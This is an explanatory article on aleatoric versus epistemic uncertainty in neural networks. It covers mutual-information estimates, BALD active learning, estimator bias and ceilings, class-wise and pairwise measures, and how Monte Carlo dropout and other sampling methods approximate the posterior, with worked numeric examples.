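# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in deep learning, and what semi-supervised training does to mutual-information estimates

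## What are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty?

A prediction can be uncertain because of randomness in the outcome (aleatoric uncertainty) or a lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Machine-learning researchers use the distinction to decide when to trust a prediction, when a person should take over, and which data to collect next.

Two neural networks can both predict 50% for different reasons. One has trained on thousands of tosses of a fair coin and gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads. The other classifies photographs of mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and gives a 50% chance of poisonous to a species missing from its training data. Training on ten thousand more tosses would leave the coin prediction at 50%, but a few labeled photographs of the new species would probably settle whether the mushroom is poisonous. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*,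 Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) draw the same contrast with the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who doesn't know the language may be evenly split on whether it means head or tail, but could easily look it up.

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that no amount of additional training data can remove, given the available inputs. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the relation between input and output, and more data could reduce it. The names come from the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge.

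Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty call for different responses. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives the example of a detector that sometimes raises false alarms. Its operators may know the false-alarm rate well without knowing whether a false alarm will come today. The main remedy is to measure something else, with a more reliable sensor or an independent one; otherwise they have to accept the noise. If nobody knows the rate, testing the detector will help. For the mushroom classifier, the equivalent is to gather more labels or, if there is no time, to defer to a person who knows mushrooms.

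The distinction may not matter to someone who has to act now. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, an older National Academies review of methods for assessing earthquake hazard, illustrates this with a coin flip. The uncertainty is all aleatoric before the flip and all epistemic afterward, while the coin is still covered, but a rational person should bet the same way in both cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant when a decision is forced, but they point out that many decisions are not. A classifier with a "reject option" can decline to answer, and its owner can gather more information first.

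### Probabilities, parameters and the posterior

A classifier assigns an input $x$ to one of $K$ classes. In a neural network, the last step is the softmax function, which turns $K$ raw scores (logits) into $K$ positive probabilities that add up to 1. We write these probabilities as $p(y \mid x, \theta)$, where $y$ is the label and $\theta$ is the set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary training returns a single $\theta$, but many other values of $\theta$ would fit the same data about as well, and they can give quite different predictions for inputs where the data do not determine the prediction.

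Bayesian statistics handles this by keeping all the settings and weighting them. It starts from a prior distribution $p(\theta)$ and multiplies it by the probability of the training data $\mathcal{D}$ under each setting, which gives the parameter posterior

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

The posterior is the probability distribution over the model's parameters given the training data. It is narrow when the data leave few settings plausible, and wide when they leave many. A prediction averages over it:

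$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, \theta_t).$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate it with the sum on the right, which uses $T$ sampled versions of the model.

Averaging loses the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show this for a coin whose probability of heads is $\alpha$. If the modeller is certain that the coin is fair, the posterior is entirely on $\alpha = 1/2$ and the predicted probability of heads is 1/2. If the modeller knows nothing and treats every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the prediction is $\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha$, which is also 1/2. The predictions differ only after new data arrive. After ten heads in a row, the certain modeller still predicts 1/2, while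 the ignorant one predicts 11/12.

To tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart without new data, one has to look at the sampled models' predictions before averaging them. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026), a paper on calibrating groups of classifiers, compares the models to doctors. Several doctors may each be too unsure to make a diagnosis, or they may make confident diagnoses that contradict each other. The average is uncertain in both cases, but disagreement is a sign that at least some of the doctors lack knowledge. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) lists disagreement as one definition of epistemic uncertainty, alongside the number of models that fit the data and the distance of an input from the training examples.

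The posterior covers uncertainty about which parameters are best within a chosen type of model, but not uncertainty about whether that type of model is right. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the first "approximation uncertainty" and the second "model uncertainty", and count both as epistemic. They argue that model uncertainty nearly vanishes for deep networks, because such networks are flexible enough to represent almost any relation. This argument assumes that the test inputs come from the same source as the training data, an assumption they acknowledge may fail.

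### Entropy

To compare predictions one needs a number for how spread out a probability distribution is. The usual choice is Shannon entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c \log p_c ,$$

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A 50/50 prediction has an entropy of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ nats, a 90/10 prediction 0.325, a 99/1 prediction 0.056, and a certain one 0. The maximum for $K$ classes is $\log K$, so about 2.303 nats for ten classes.

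The 50% predictions for the coin and the mushroom both have a predictive entropy, meaning the entropy of the averaged prediction, of 0.693 nats. Suppose every sampled coin model gives 50/50, while half of the sampled mushroom models give 99% poisonous and the other half 99% edible. The average entropy of the separate predictions is then 0.693 nats for the coin and 0.056 for the mushroom. The mutual-information estimate is predictive entropy minus this average.

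### From risk analysis to deep learning

Engineers distinguished aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty long before deep learning. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) traces the terms through the engineering literature, which dates the use of probability for both chance and ignorance to the late 1600s. Earthquake-hazard analysts have used the two terms widely since the 1980s, according to *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses*.

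The engineers' definitions left much to the analyst's judgment. Hora (1996), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in probability elicitation*, wrote about how to question experts on quantities that nobody can measure precisely, with hazardous waste disposal as the main example. He held that an uncertainty may count as aleatory or epistemic "according to the goals of the risk process". For Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model. The distinction mattered to them in practice because epistemic uncertainty can make separate events depend on each other. For instance, if engineers are unsure how strong a batch of steel is, the beams made from it will tend to be all stronger or all weaker than expected, and a calculation that treats the beams as independent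 will understate the chance that several fail together.

A few machine-learning researchers were using the terms by the early 2010s. Bickford Smith and colleagues credit the terms' popularity to Yarin Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis and two 2017 papers, including Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*. Kendall and Gal cite Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen for the two categories, but their definitions refer less to the modeller's purposes. They describe aleatoric uncertainty as noise "inherent in the observations" and epistemic uncertainty as whatever can be "explained away given enough data".

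### The regression version

Kendall and Gal's clearest formula is for regression, where the output is a number and variance takes the place of entropy. In their example, a network predicts the depth of each pixel in a photograph (how far away it is). For each pixel, the network outputs a predicted mean $\mu$ and a predicted variance $\sigma^2$.

No training example comes with a label for its noise, so the network has to learn $\sigma^2$ from its errors. In the basic version of the method, the loss for one pixel with true depth $y$ is

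$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 .$$

When the network predicts more noise at a pixel by raising $\sigma^2$, the error there counts for less in the first term, but the second term grows. For a fixed error, the loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the squared error. Over many similar pixels, the predicted variance therefore settles near their typical squared error.

Now draw $T$ versions of the network. Under version $t$ the expected value of $y^2$ is $\sigma_t^2 + \mu_t^2$. Averaging this over the versions and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives the total variance:

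$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sigma_t^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mu_t^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mu_t\Big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the mean of the predicted variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of the predicted means. If three versions predict that a pixel is 4, 5 and 6 metres away, each with a variance of 0.25 square metres, the aleatoric part is 0.25 and the epistemic part is 0.67, for a total of 0.92. If all three predicted 5 metres with a variance of 0.92, the total would be the same, but the epistemic part would be zero.

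Kendall and Gal tested whether the two parts behave as their names suggest. They trained networks to predict depth, using a quarter, half and all of the 400 training images in the Make3D dataset, and drew 50 versions of each network by switching off random units. They also tested the networks on NYUv2, a separate dataset of indoor scenes. These scenes are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning they are unlike the networks' training data. The figures are averages over all test pixels.

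| Training data | Test data | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |

These results are roughly what one would hope for. With four times the data, the epistemic part fell by almost two thirds, while the aleatoric part barely changed. The unfamiliar scenes raised only the epistemic part.

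In Kendall and Gal's second experiment, the network classified each pixel of a street scene. They measured aleatoric uncertainty by entropy and epistemic uncertainty by the variance of the logits. When they moved the fully trained network from streets to the indoor scenes, the epistemic measure rose almost ninefold, but the aleatoric measure also rose, from 0.111 to 0.264. They nevertheless concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), the longer version of the paper by Bickford Smith and colleagues, lists that conclusion as misleading. This criticism is part of a wider dispute over whether these formulas separate the two kinds of uncertainty at all.

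Heiss and colleagues note that the softmax outputs of modern networks tend to stay overconfident far from the training data. The mushroom network's 50% is a reasonable output for a new species, but a real network might well have given a 95% probability that the mushroom was edible.

### Why the boundary moves

Aleatoric uncertainty is defined relative to the inputs available, so changing the inputs can change it. Heiss and colleagues imagine a model that predicts whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area alone. Some houses with the same price and floor area sell within a month and others don't. More sales records won't remove that uncertainty, but adding location as an input might reduce it.

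For example, suppose half of the houses with a given price and area sell within the month, which gives 0.693 nats of apparently irreducible uncertainty. Suppose also that equal numbers of these houses come from two neighbourhoods, where 90% and 10% of them sell. Adding the neighbourhood as an input lowers the average entropy to 0.325 nats, which removes more than half of the uncertainty that seemed irreducible. But the model has to learn the two rates, each from half as many houses. Until it has, some of the uncertainty that used to be aleatoric is epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman expect that, in general, adding features reduces aleatoric uncertainty and increases epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit.

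The National Academies earthquake panel describes the same trade. An analyst can treat earthquakes in a region as random events, or model individual faults whose positions and stresses are mostly unknown. The total uncertainty about future earthquakes is about the same, but far more of it is epistemic in the model with faults. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, calls the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. That seems right, but the split is not arbitrary, because once someone has fixed the inputs and the type of model, the amount of uncertainty that more data would remove is a matter of fact.

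*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some ignorance remains however much data you collect from the usual source, and that only data from a different source can reduce it. If every training photograph shows the mushroom's cap from above, and only the underside distinguishes two species, one photograph from below might help where another million from above would not. Kendall and Gal's street-scene network may be an example of this. Training it on four times as many street scenes did not lower its epistemic measure on indoor scenes, which went from 10.9 to 11.8 (in thousandths).

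A labelled example is an input together with its correct output, and an unlabelled example is the input alone. Labels are usually more expensive to get than inputs, since anyone can download a million photographs of mushrooms but an expert has to identify each one. Active learning tries to use the expert's time well by letting an algorithm choose which examples to label next. The algorithm needs to tell epistemic uncertainty from aleatoric uncertainty, or it will keep selecting examples whose outcomes are random, such as coin tosses.

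Semi-supervised training reduces the need for labels in a different way, by using a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, either jointly or by pretraining on the unlabelled ones first. From many unlabelled photographs, a model can learn which mushrooms look alike, though not which are poisonous, so a single label may then serve for a whole group. Sampled versions of a model trained this way may disagree much less than before. Their agreement alone does not show whether they have learned more or whether the training pushed them all towards the same guess.

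## How does mutual information measure epistemic uncertainty?

The mutual information between two unknown quantities is the average amount that learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. For a classifier, the two quantities are an input's label and the model's parameters. The model can learn from an expert's label for an unfamiliar mushroom if that label would rule out many of the parameter settings that fit the data so far, but the result of a fair coin toss would rule out none of them.

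The idea goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed a measure of the information an experiment provides in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). He had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world, not to reach a decision. The experimenter starts with a probability distribution over the parameters, and the experiment is worth however much it lowers the entropy of that distribution. If the experiment consists of asking for the label $y$ of an input $x$, its expected value is

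$$H[\theta \mid \mathcal{D}] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[\theta \mid \mathcal{D}, x, y]\big].$$

The first term is the current uncertainty about the parameters, and the second is their average uncertainty after seeing the label. The label is still unknown, so the average $\mathbb{E}_y$ weights each possible label by the probability the model currently gives it.

### The derivation

Mutual information compares the joint distribution of label and parameters with what it would be if the two were independent:

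$$I(y; \theta \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(y, \theta \mid x, \mathcal{D})}{p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})\; p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})}\right].$$

The denominator has $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$ rather than $p(\theta \mid x, \mathcal{D})$ because, in an ordinary classifier, an input without its label doesn't change the posterior over parameters.

The numerator factors in two ways. If we write it as $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}, x, y)\, p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})$, the probability of the label cancels, and what remains is Lindley's expected drop in entropy. If we write it as $p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$, the probability of the parameters cancels instead:

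$$I(y; \theta \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\sum_{y} p(y \mid x, \theta) \log \frac{p(y \mid x, \theta)}{p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})}\right].$$

The sum in brackets is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The mutual information is also the average KL divergence of the sampled predictions from their mean, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if all the plausible parameter settings make the same prediction.

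Splitting the logarithm of the ratio into two logarithms gives the formula that people actually compute:

$$I(y; \theta \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \underbrace{H\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, p(y \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{predictive entropy}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, H\big[p(y \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{average entropy}}.$$

A small example shows that the three versions agree. Suppose only two parameter settings, A and B, are still plausible, each with probability 1/2. For one input, both settings give a positive label a probability of 0.5. For another, A gives it 0.95 and B gives it 0.05. The averaged prediction is 0.5 for both inputs, so both have a predictive entropy of 0.693 nats. The average entropy of the two settings' individual predictions is 0.693 nats for the first input and 0.199 for the second. Mutual information is the difference between these two entropies, which is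 0 for the first input and 0.495 nats for the second (calculated before rounding).

Seeing the label can reduce the uncertainty about whether A or B is right, which starts at 0.693 nats. On the first input, A and B predict either label equally well, so seeing it changes nothing. On the second, a positive label raises the probability that A is right from 0.5 to 0.95, and a negative label does the same for B. Either label leaves 0.199 nats of uncertainty, a drop of 0.495. The KL divergence of a 95/5 prediction from a 50/50 one, $0.95 \log 1.9 + 0.05 \log 0.1$, is also 0.495.

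### From Lindley to BALD

David MacKay brought Lindley's idea to machine learning in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992). He derived three criteria for choosing the next measurement, which differ in what the learner wants information about. One is the information gained about the parameters. MacKay warned that all three assume the set of hypotheses contains the truth, which "may prove to be their main weakness". *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) applies the same condition to mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, requiring both the prior and the form of the model to be right.

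Using Lindley's expression directly takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 unlabelled photographs and ten possible labels, it requires computing a new posterior for each of the 100,000 combinations of photograph and label, then the entropy of each posterior over what may be millions of parameters. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) avoids this with the rearrangement above, which needs only the current posterior and entropies over the ten labels. The paper applies it to Gaussian process classifiers, which in effect have infinitely many parameters, so Lindley's expression is not well defined for them.

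Houlsby and colleagues looked for inputs on which the averaged prediction is uncertain but the individual parameter settings give confident predictions. They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) because these are the inputs on which the settings disagree most. An older method, maximum entropy sampling, uses only the predictive entropy. This works if the noise is the same for every input, since the second term is then a constant. If the noise varies, it can fail. In the example with A and B, maximum entropy sampling gives both inputs the same score, while BALD picks the second input.

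BALD greedily chooses the best next label because finding the best whole set of labels is computationally intractable. A more serious limitation is that its score counts all information about the parameters, even information that doesn't help with the inputs that matter. In *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning*, Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021) give an example with one input variable in which the BALD score keeps rising as the input moves away from the existing data. A larger pool of unlabelled examples contains more extreme ones, so it can make BALD's choices worse. The paper returns to another of MacKay's criteria, the expected information about predictions on typical test inputs.

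The score is also only a forecast based on the model's current beliefs. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that BALD can be used to estimate how much a model's predictive entropy would fall with unlimited further data. In the cases they studied, it tended to estimate this less accurately than the current predictive entropy did, yet it was better for choosing training examples. A score can therefore be useful for choosing which examples to label without accurately measuring reducible uncertainty.

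### Estimating it from samples

For a neural network, the averages over $\theta$ become averages over $T$ sampled models, from dropout, an ensemble or some other method. If model $t$ predicts the class probabilities $p_t$, the estimate is

$$\hat{I}(x) = H\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Big) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t).$$

For example, suppose three models classify a mushroom as edible, mildly toxic or deadly.

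| | Edible | Mildly toxic | Deadly | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.802 |
| Model 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.639 |
| Model 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.943 |
| Average prediction | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.943 |

The three separate entropies average 0.795, so the estimate is 0.943 − 0.795, or about 0.149 nats. This method averages the models' probabilities. Averaging their logits instead can make the estimate negative, which is impossible for mutual information. For example, if one model gives 50/50 and another 99/1, averaging their logits gives −0.07 nats.

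The estimate cannot exceed $\log T$, because it equals the mutual information between the label and the identity of a model picked at random from the $T$, and the uncertainty about that identity is only $\log T$. It also cannot exceed $\log K$ for $K$ classes. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) combines the two limits into $\log \min(K, T)$. With ten classes, five models can reach at most 1.609 nats, while ten can reach 2.303. With two classes, five models cannot reach the limit of $\log 2$ (0.693 nats) because they can't split evenly. They can reach at most 0.673 nats, when all five are fully confident and split three to two.

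Christensen and colleagues also found a less obvious limit on mutual information for confident models. With two classes, an averaged prediction of 98/2 has an entropy of 0.098 nats. With enough sampled models, all of that could be mutual information if 98% of the models were sure of the first class and 2% were sure of the second. Five models can't split that way, and the closest they can get is four that are sure of the first class and one that predicts 90/10. Their average entropy is 0.065 nats, which leaves at most 0.033 for mutual information. Christensen and colleagues proved that this arrangement gives the maximum for two classes and conjectured that the same pattern holds for more.

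The estimate is too low on average even when the true mutual information is well below these ceilings. For example, settings A and B predict 0.95 and 0.05 and have a true mutual information of 0.495 nats. If we draw two models at random, half the time we get the same setting twice and the estimate is 0. The other half of the time it is 0.495, so the average is 0.247. With ten models, the average is 0.452.

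This bias comes entirely from the first term, because the average of the separate entropies is unbiased, like any sample mean. Entropy is a concave function (its graph bends downward), so the entropy of a mean that fluctuates from sample to sample is, on average, lower than the entropy of the true mean. A small sample of models therefore tends to show less disagreement than the posterior it came from.

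Christensen and colleagues correct for this with the jackknife, a standard method that recomputes the estimate with each model left out in turn and extrapolates from the change. For two models, it doubles the estimate. In the example, doubling removes the bias, giving exactly the right average of 0.495, but it adds noise. Any single result is either 0 or 0.989, and 0.989 is above the maximum possible with two classes.

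### When the disagreement is small

If the sampled predictions are close to their mean, the mutual information depends almost entirely on their variances. Write $\mu_k$ for the mean probability of class $k$ and expand the entropy of one sampled prediction $p$ around the mean prediction $\mu$:

$$H(p) \approx H(\mu) - \sum_k (1 + \log \mu_k)(p_k - \mu_k) - \sum_k \frac{(p_k - \mu_k)^2}{2\mu_k}.$$

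Averaging over the samples makes the middle term vanish, because the deviations from a mean average to zero. The squared deviations average to the variance. Subtracting the result from $H(\mu)$ gives

$$I(y;\theta \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p_k]}{2\mu_k}.$$

When half of the models predict 0.6 and half predict 0.4, the approximation gives 0.0200 nats and the exact mutual information is 0.0201. When the predictions are 0.95 and 0.05, each class has a variance of 0.2025 and the approximation gives 0.405 nats, which is 18% below the exact 0.495.

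Because of the division by $\mu_k$, the same amount of disagreement adds more to the mutual information when the outcome is nearly certain. If the sampled probabilities have a standard deviation of two percentage points, the mutual information for two classes is about 0.0008 nats around a mean of 50% and 0.0042 around a mean of 5%. This makes sense for a measure of how much there is to learn, since it takes fewer labels to tell a rate of 3% from 7% than to tell 48% from 52%.

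The approximation also indicates how fast the mutual information should shrink as the number of labelled examples $n$ grows. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, proved that it falls in proportion to $1/n$ if the model is correct, the data eventually determine a single parameter setting, and some technical conditions hold. Large neural networks violate the second condition because many settings of their parameters give identical predictions. The theorem therefore describes how an ideal measure would behave, without guaranteeing that any particular network will match it. The epistemic variance of Kendall and Gal's depth network fell by 64% with four times the data, fairly close to the 75% that $1/n$ would imply.

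The variance formula also shows how the number of samples affects comparisons between inputs. The average of $T$ sampled predictions fluctuates with a variance of $\mathrm{Var}[p_k]/T$, so by the same expansion its entropy is too low by about $1/T$ of the mutual information. Estimates are therefore about 20% too low with five samples and about 2% too low with fifty. This bias lowers the estimate for every input by roughly the same fraction, so it doesn't change their order. Random error is more of a problem. If the sampled probabilities for two classes follow a bell curve, the estimate from five samples has a relative error of around 70%, which is easily enough to swap the order of two inputs. With fifty samples, the error is about 20%.

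### Which classes are in dispute

The approximation is a sum over classes, so it can show which classes the models disagree about. In the mushroom table, "edible" contributes 0.075 nats, "mildly toxic" contributes 0.060, and "deadly" contributes nothing because all three models gave it a probability of 10%. A single number would not distinguish this from disagreement about whether the mushroom is deadly.

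In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) use these contributions to decide which cases a classifier should pass to a person. The variance of a class's probability is necessarily small when the class is rare. If the mean probability is 1%, for example, the variance can be at most about 0.01. Dividing by the mean compensates for this. Mutual information can also be split exactly by class, with $\mathbb{E}[p_k \log(p_k/\mu_k)]$ for class $k$, but this term also goes to zero as the class becomes rare.

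Their main test used photographs of the retina, graded for damage from diabetes, with two of the four grades requiring treatment. With 30 sampled models, the sum of the class contributions ranked 7,948 test images almost exactly as mutual information did (a rank correlation of 0.998). The benefit came from scoring images by the two serious grades alone. The classifier handed over the fifth of the images with the highest scores and graded the rest. Among the serious cases it kept, it wrongly graded 33.9% as not needing treatment when the score was mutual information, 30.2% when it was the larger of the two serious grades' contributions, and 40.9% when it was based on the raw variances of those grades.

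The class-specific score's advantage over mutual information depended on how Toure and Stephens sampled the models. Over all possible shares of images handed over, it cut the overall error measure by about a third, from 0.436 to 0.285. When they switched to dropout, the two scores gave nearly equal error values, 0.425 and 0.419.

They also propose a check on the approximation, based on how lopsided the sampled probabilities are. The approximation passed for more than 94% of the images in the mild grades, but for only 63% in the most serious grade, where reliability matters most. The check can also miss errors. In the example with 0.95 and 0.05, the predictions are symmetrical around their mean, so the approximation passes despite being off by 18%.

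### Comparing the models in pairs

Mutual information compares each sampled prediction with the average of all of them. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, object that this treats the average as if it were the truth. Any of the sampled models might be the true one, but perhaps no plausible model makes the averaged prediction. In the example, A predicts 0.95, B predicts 0.05 and nothing predicts 0.5. They propose comparing the models with each other instead, by drawing two at random and taking the expected KL divergence between their predictions:

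$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\theta}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x, \theta)\,\|\,p(y \mid x, \tilde\theta)\big)\big].$$

This pairwise divergence is the mutual information plus the average KL divergence of the mean from the sampled predictions, which is the same comparison in reverse order. In the example, the two terms are 0.495 and 0.830 nats, which sum to 1.325 nats. The table compares the measures when half the models give one prediction and half the other.

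| Sampled predictions | Mutual information | Variance approximation | Pairwise divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.041 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.193 | 0.180 | 0.416 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.495 | 0.405 | 1.325 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.685 | 0.498 | 3.446 |

When the sampled models disagree strongly, the pairwise divergence keeps growing as they become more confident in contradictory answers, while mutual information levels off near 0.693. When they disagree weakly, the pairwise divergence is about twice the mutual information, and the two measures rank inputs in nearly the same order. If training has made the sampled models agree, switching to the pairwise measure won't recover the lost signal.

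Schweighofer and colleagues tested both measures on ImageNet classifiers, using two sets of difficult images and four ways of sampling models. They scored each measure by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen difficult image gets a higher value than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. The pairwise measure scored higher than mutual information in seven of the eight comparisons. On out-of-distribution images, it scored 0.720 against 0.682 with dropout, but only 0.718 against 0.717 with an ensemble of complete networks. With the ensemble, mutual information scored higher on photographs chosen because classifiers tend to get them wrong, at 0.890 against 0.880.

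The objection to averaging applies most when mutual information is read as a distance from the truth, because that reading uses the average prediction as a stand-in for the truth. Reading it as the expected drop in uncertainty about the parameters requires no stand-in, since the average is the right forecast for someone who doesn't know which model is correct. A later paper, *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024), takes a more accommodating view. It sorts nine measures by which model makes the prediction and what stands in for the truth, and recommends matching the measure to the model in use. It also acknowledges that the average often works well in practice and is the only one of the three stand-ins that guarantees a finite result.

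### Level and ranking

A mutual-information estimate can look uninformative because it is close to zero for every input, or because it doesn't rank the inputs usefully. People often confuse these problems, but a model can have one without the other.

Suppose a model's mutual-information estimates for three mushrooms are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02 nats, and after a change in training they are 0.003, 0.001 and 0.0002. The level has dropped a hundredfold, but the ranking is the same. BALD would still select the first mushroom for labelling, and the AUROC would not change, since it depends only on order. But a rule such as "ask an expert if the estimate is above 0.05" would have flagged two mushrooms before the change and would flag none after it. Estimates of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.30 have the opposite problem, because their level is high enough but they barely separate the mushrooms.

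Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with between 4 million and 41 million parameters and tested whether the mutual-information estimate could identify images from three classes designated as out-of-distribution. The larger networks had lower estimates overall but were better at detecting the out-of-distribution images.

A measure that differs greatly between two groups on average doesn't necessarily rank individual patients well, as Toure and Stephens found with hospital records. They trained a model on intensive-care patients and tested it on newborns. On average, the total variance of the predictions was 1.71 times as high for newborns, while mutual information was only 1.61 times as high. Yet mutual information was better at telling individual newborns from the other patients, with an AUROC of 0.802 against 0.778. Most of the variance scores in both groups were near zero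 and a few were very high, so the difference in averages was little help in telling which group a patient belonged to.

If the level of the estimates is very low, rounding can eventually damage their ranking. Each estimate is a small difference between two entropies that may be much larger, and computers round those entropies. Near 0.69, the 16-bit "bfloat16" format common in deep learning can only represent numbers in steps of about 0.004, so it could not reliably separate the three mushrooms with the shrunken estimates. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic could separate them, because its steps there are about 0.00000006.

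## Where do the sampled models come from?

The formula for mutual information requires models sampled from the parameter posterior. For a large network, practitioners have to sample from a substitute distribution instead. Every substitute misses some of the disagreement between models drawn from the posterior, and some substitutes add disagreement that those models wouldn't show.

A model with two weights can illustrate the differences. Suppose it predicts a mushroom's toxin level by adding one weight if the stem has a ring and another if the cap has white spots. The training data contain 99 mushrooms with both features and none with only one, so they determine the sum of the weights but not the individual weights. If each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the measurements have a noise variance of 1, the posterior variance of the prediction is 0.010 for another mushroom with both features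 and 0.503 for one with only a ring. The table compares these exact values with the variances each sampling method would give.

| Method | Ring and spots | Ring only |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.010 | 0.503 |
| Dropout at a rate of 0.1, trained weights both 1 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| Ensemble, starting weights with variance 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| The same ensemble with weight decay | 0 | 0 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.020 | 0.010 |
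| Full Laplace approximation | 0.010 | 0.503 |
| Diagonal Laplace approximation | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Markov chain, run long enough | 0.010 | 0.503 |

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. At every training step, it switches off each unit with probability $p$, the dropout rate, and multiplies the remaining units' outputs by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the average signal the same. Practitioners normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same input through the network many times, with different units switched off each time. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that this can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. In the approximating distribution, each unit's weights are either their trained values or zero.

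Only the choice of dropped units is random, while the trained weights and the dropout rate stay fixed. Each sample takes one pass through the network and needs no extra training or storage. But every sample is a thinned copy of the same trained network, so the samples never include a very different network that fits the data equally well.

### What the dropout rate decides

In the two-weight model, dropout multiplies each weight $w$ by either 0 or $1/(1-p)$. Each weight that applies to a mushroom therefore adds a variance of

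$$w^2\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At a rate of 0.1 this is a ninth of the squared weight, and at 0.5 it is the whole squared weight. The formula does not include the number of training examples. With 990 mushrooms instead of 99, the exact variance for a mushroom with both features would fall about tenfold, but the dropout variance would still be 0.222. The dropout variance also grows with the size of the prediction, so the familiar mushroom gets twice the variance of the unfamiliar one.

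*Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) argues from a single-layer linear network that the amount of training data does not in itself affect dropout's epistemic estimate, so the dropout rate has to be adjusted to match the amount of data. It reports the same behaviour in larger networks.

That conclusion is too strong if it means the spread can never shrink. Kendall and Gal's depth network used dropout, and its epistemic variance fell with more data. This is probably because dropout is also on during training, when the loss is lower for weights whose output changes little when units are dropped. More data may help a deep network find such weights. But nothing makes the spread shrink at the same rate as the posterior.

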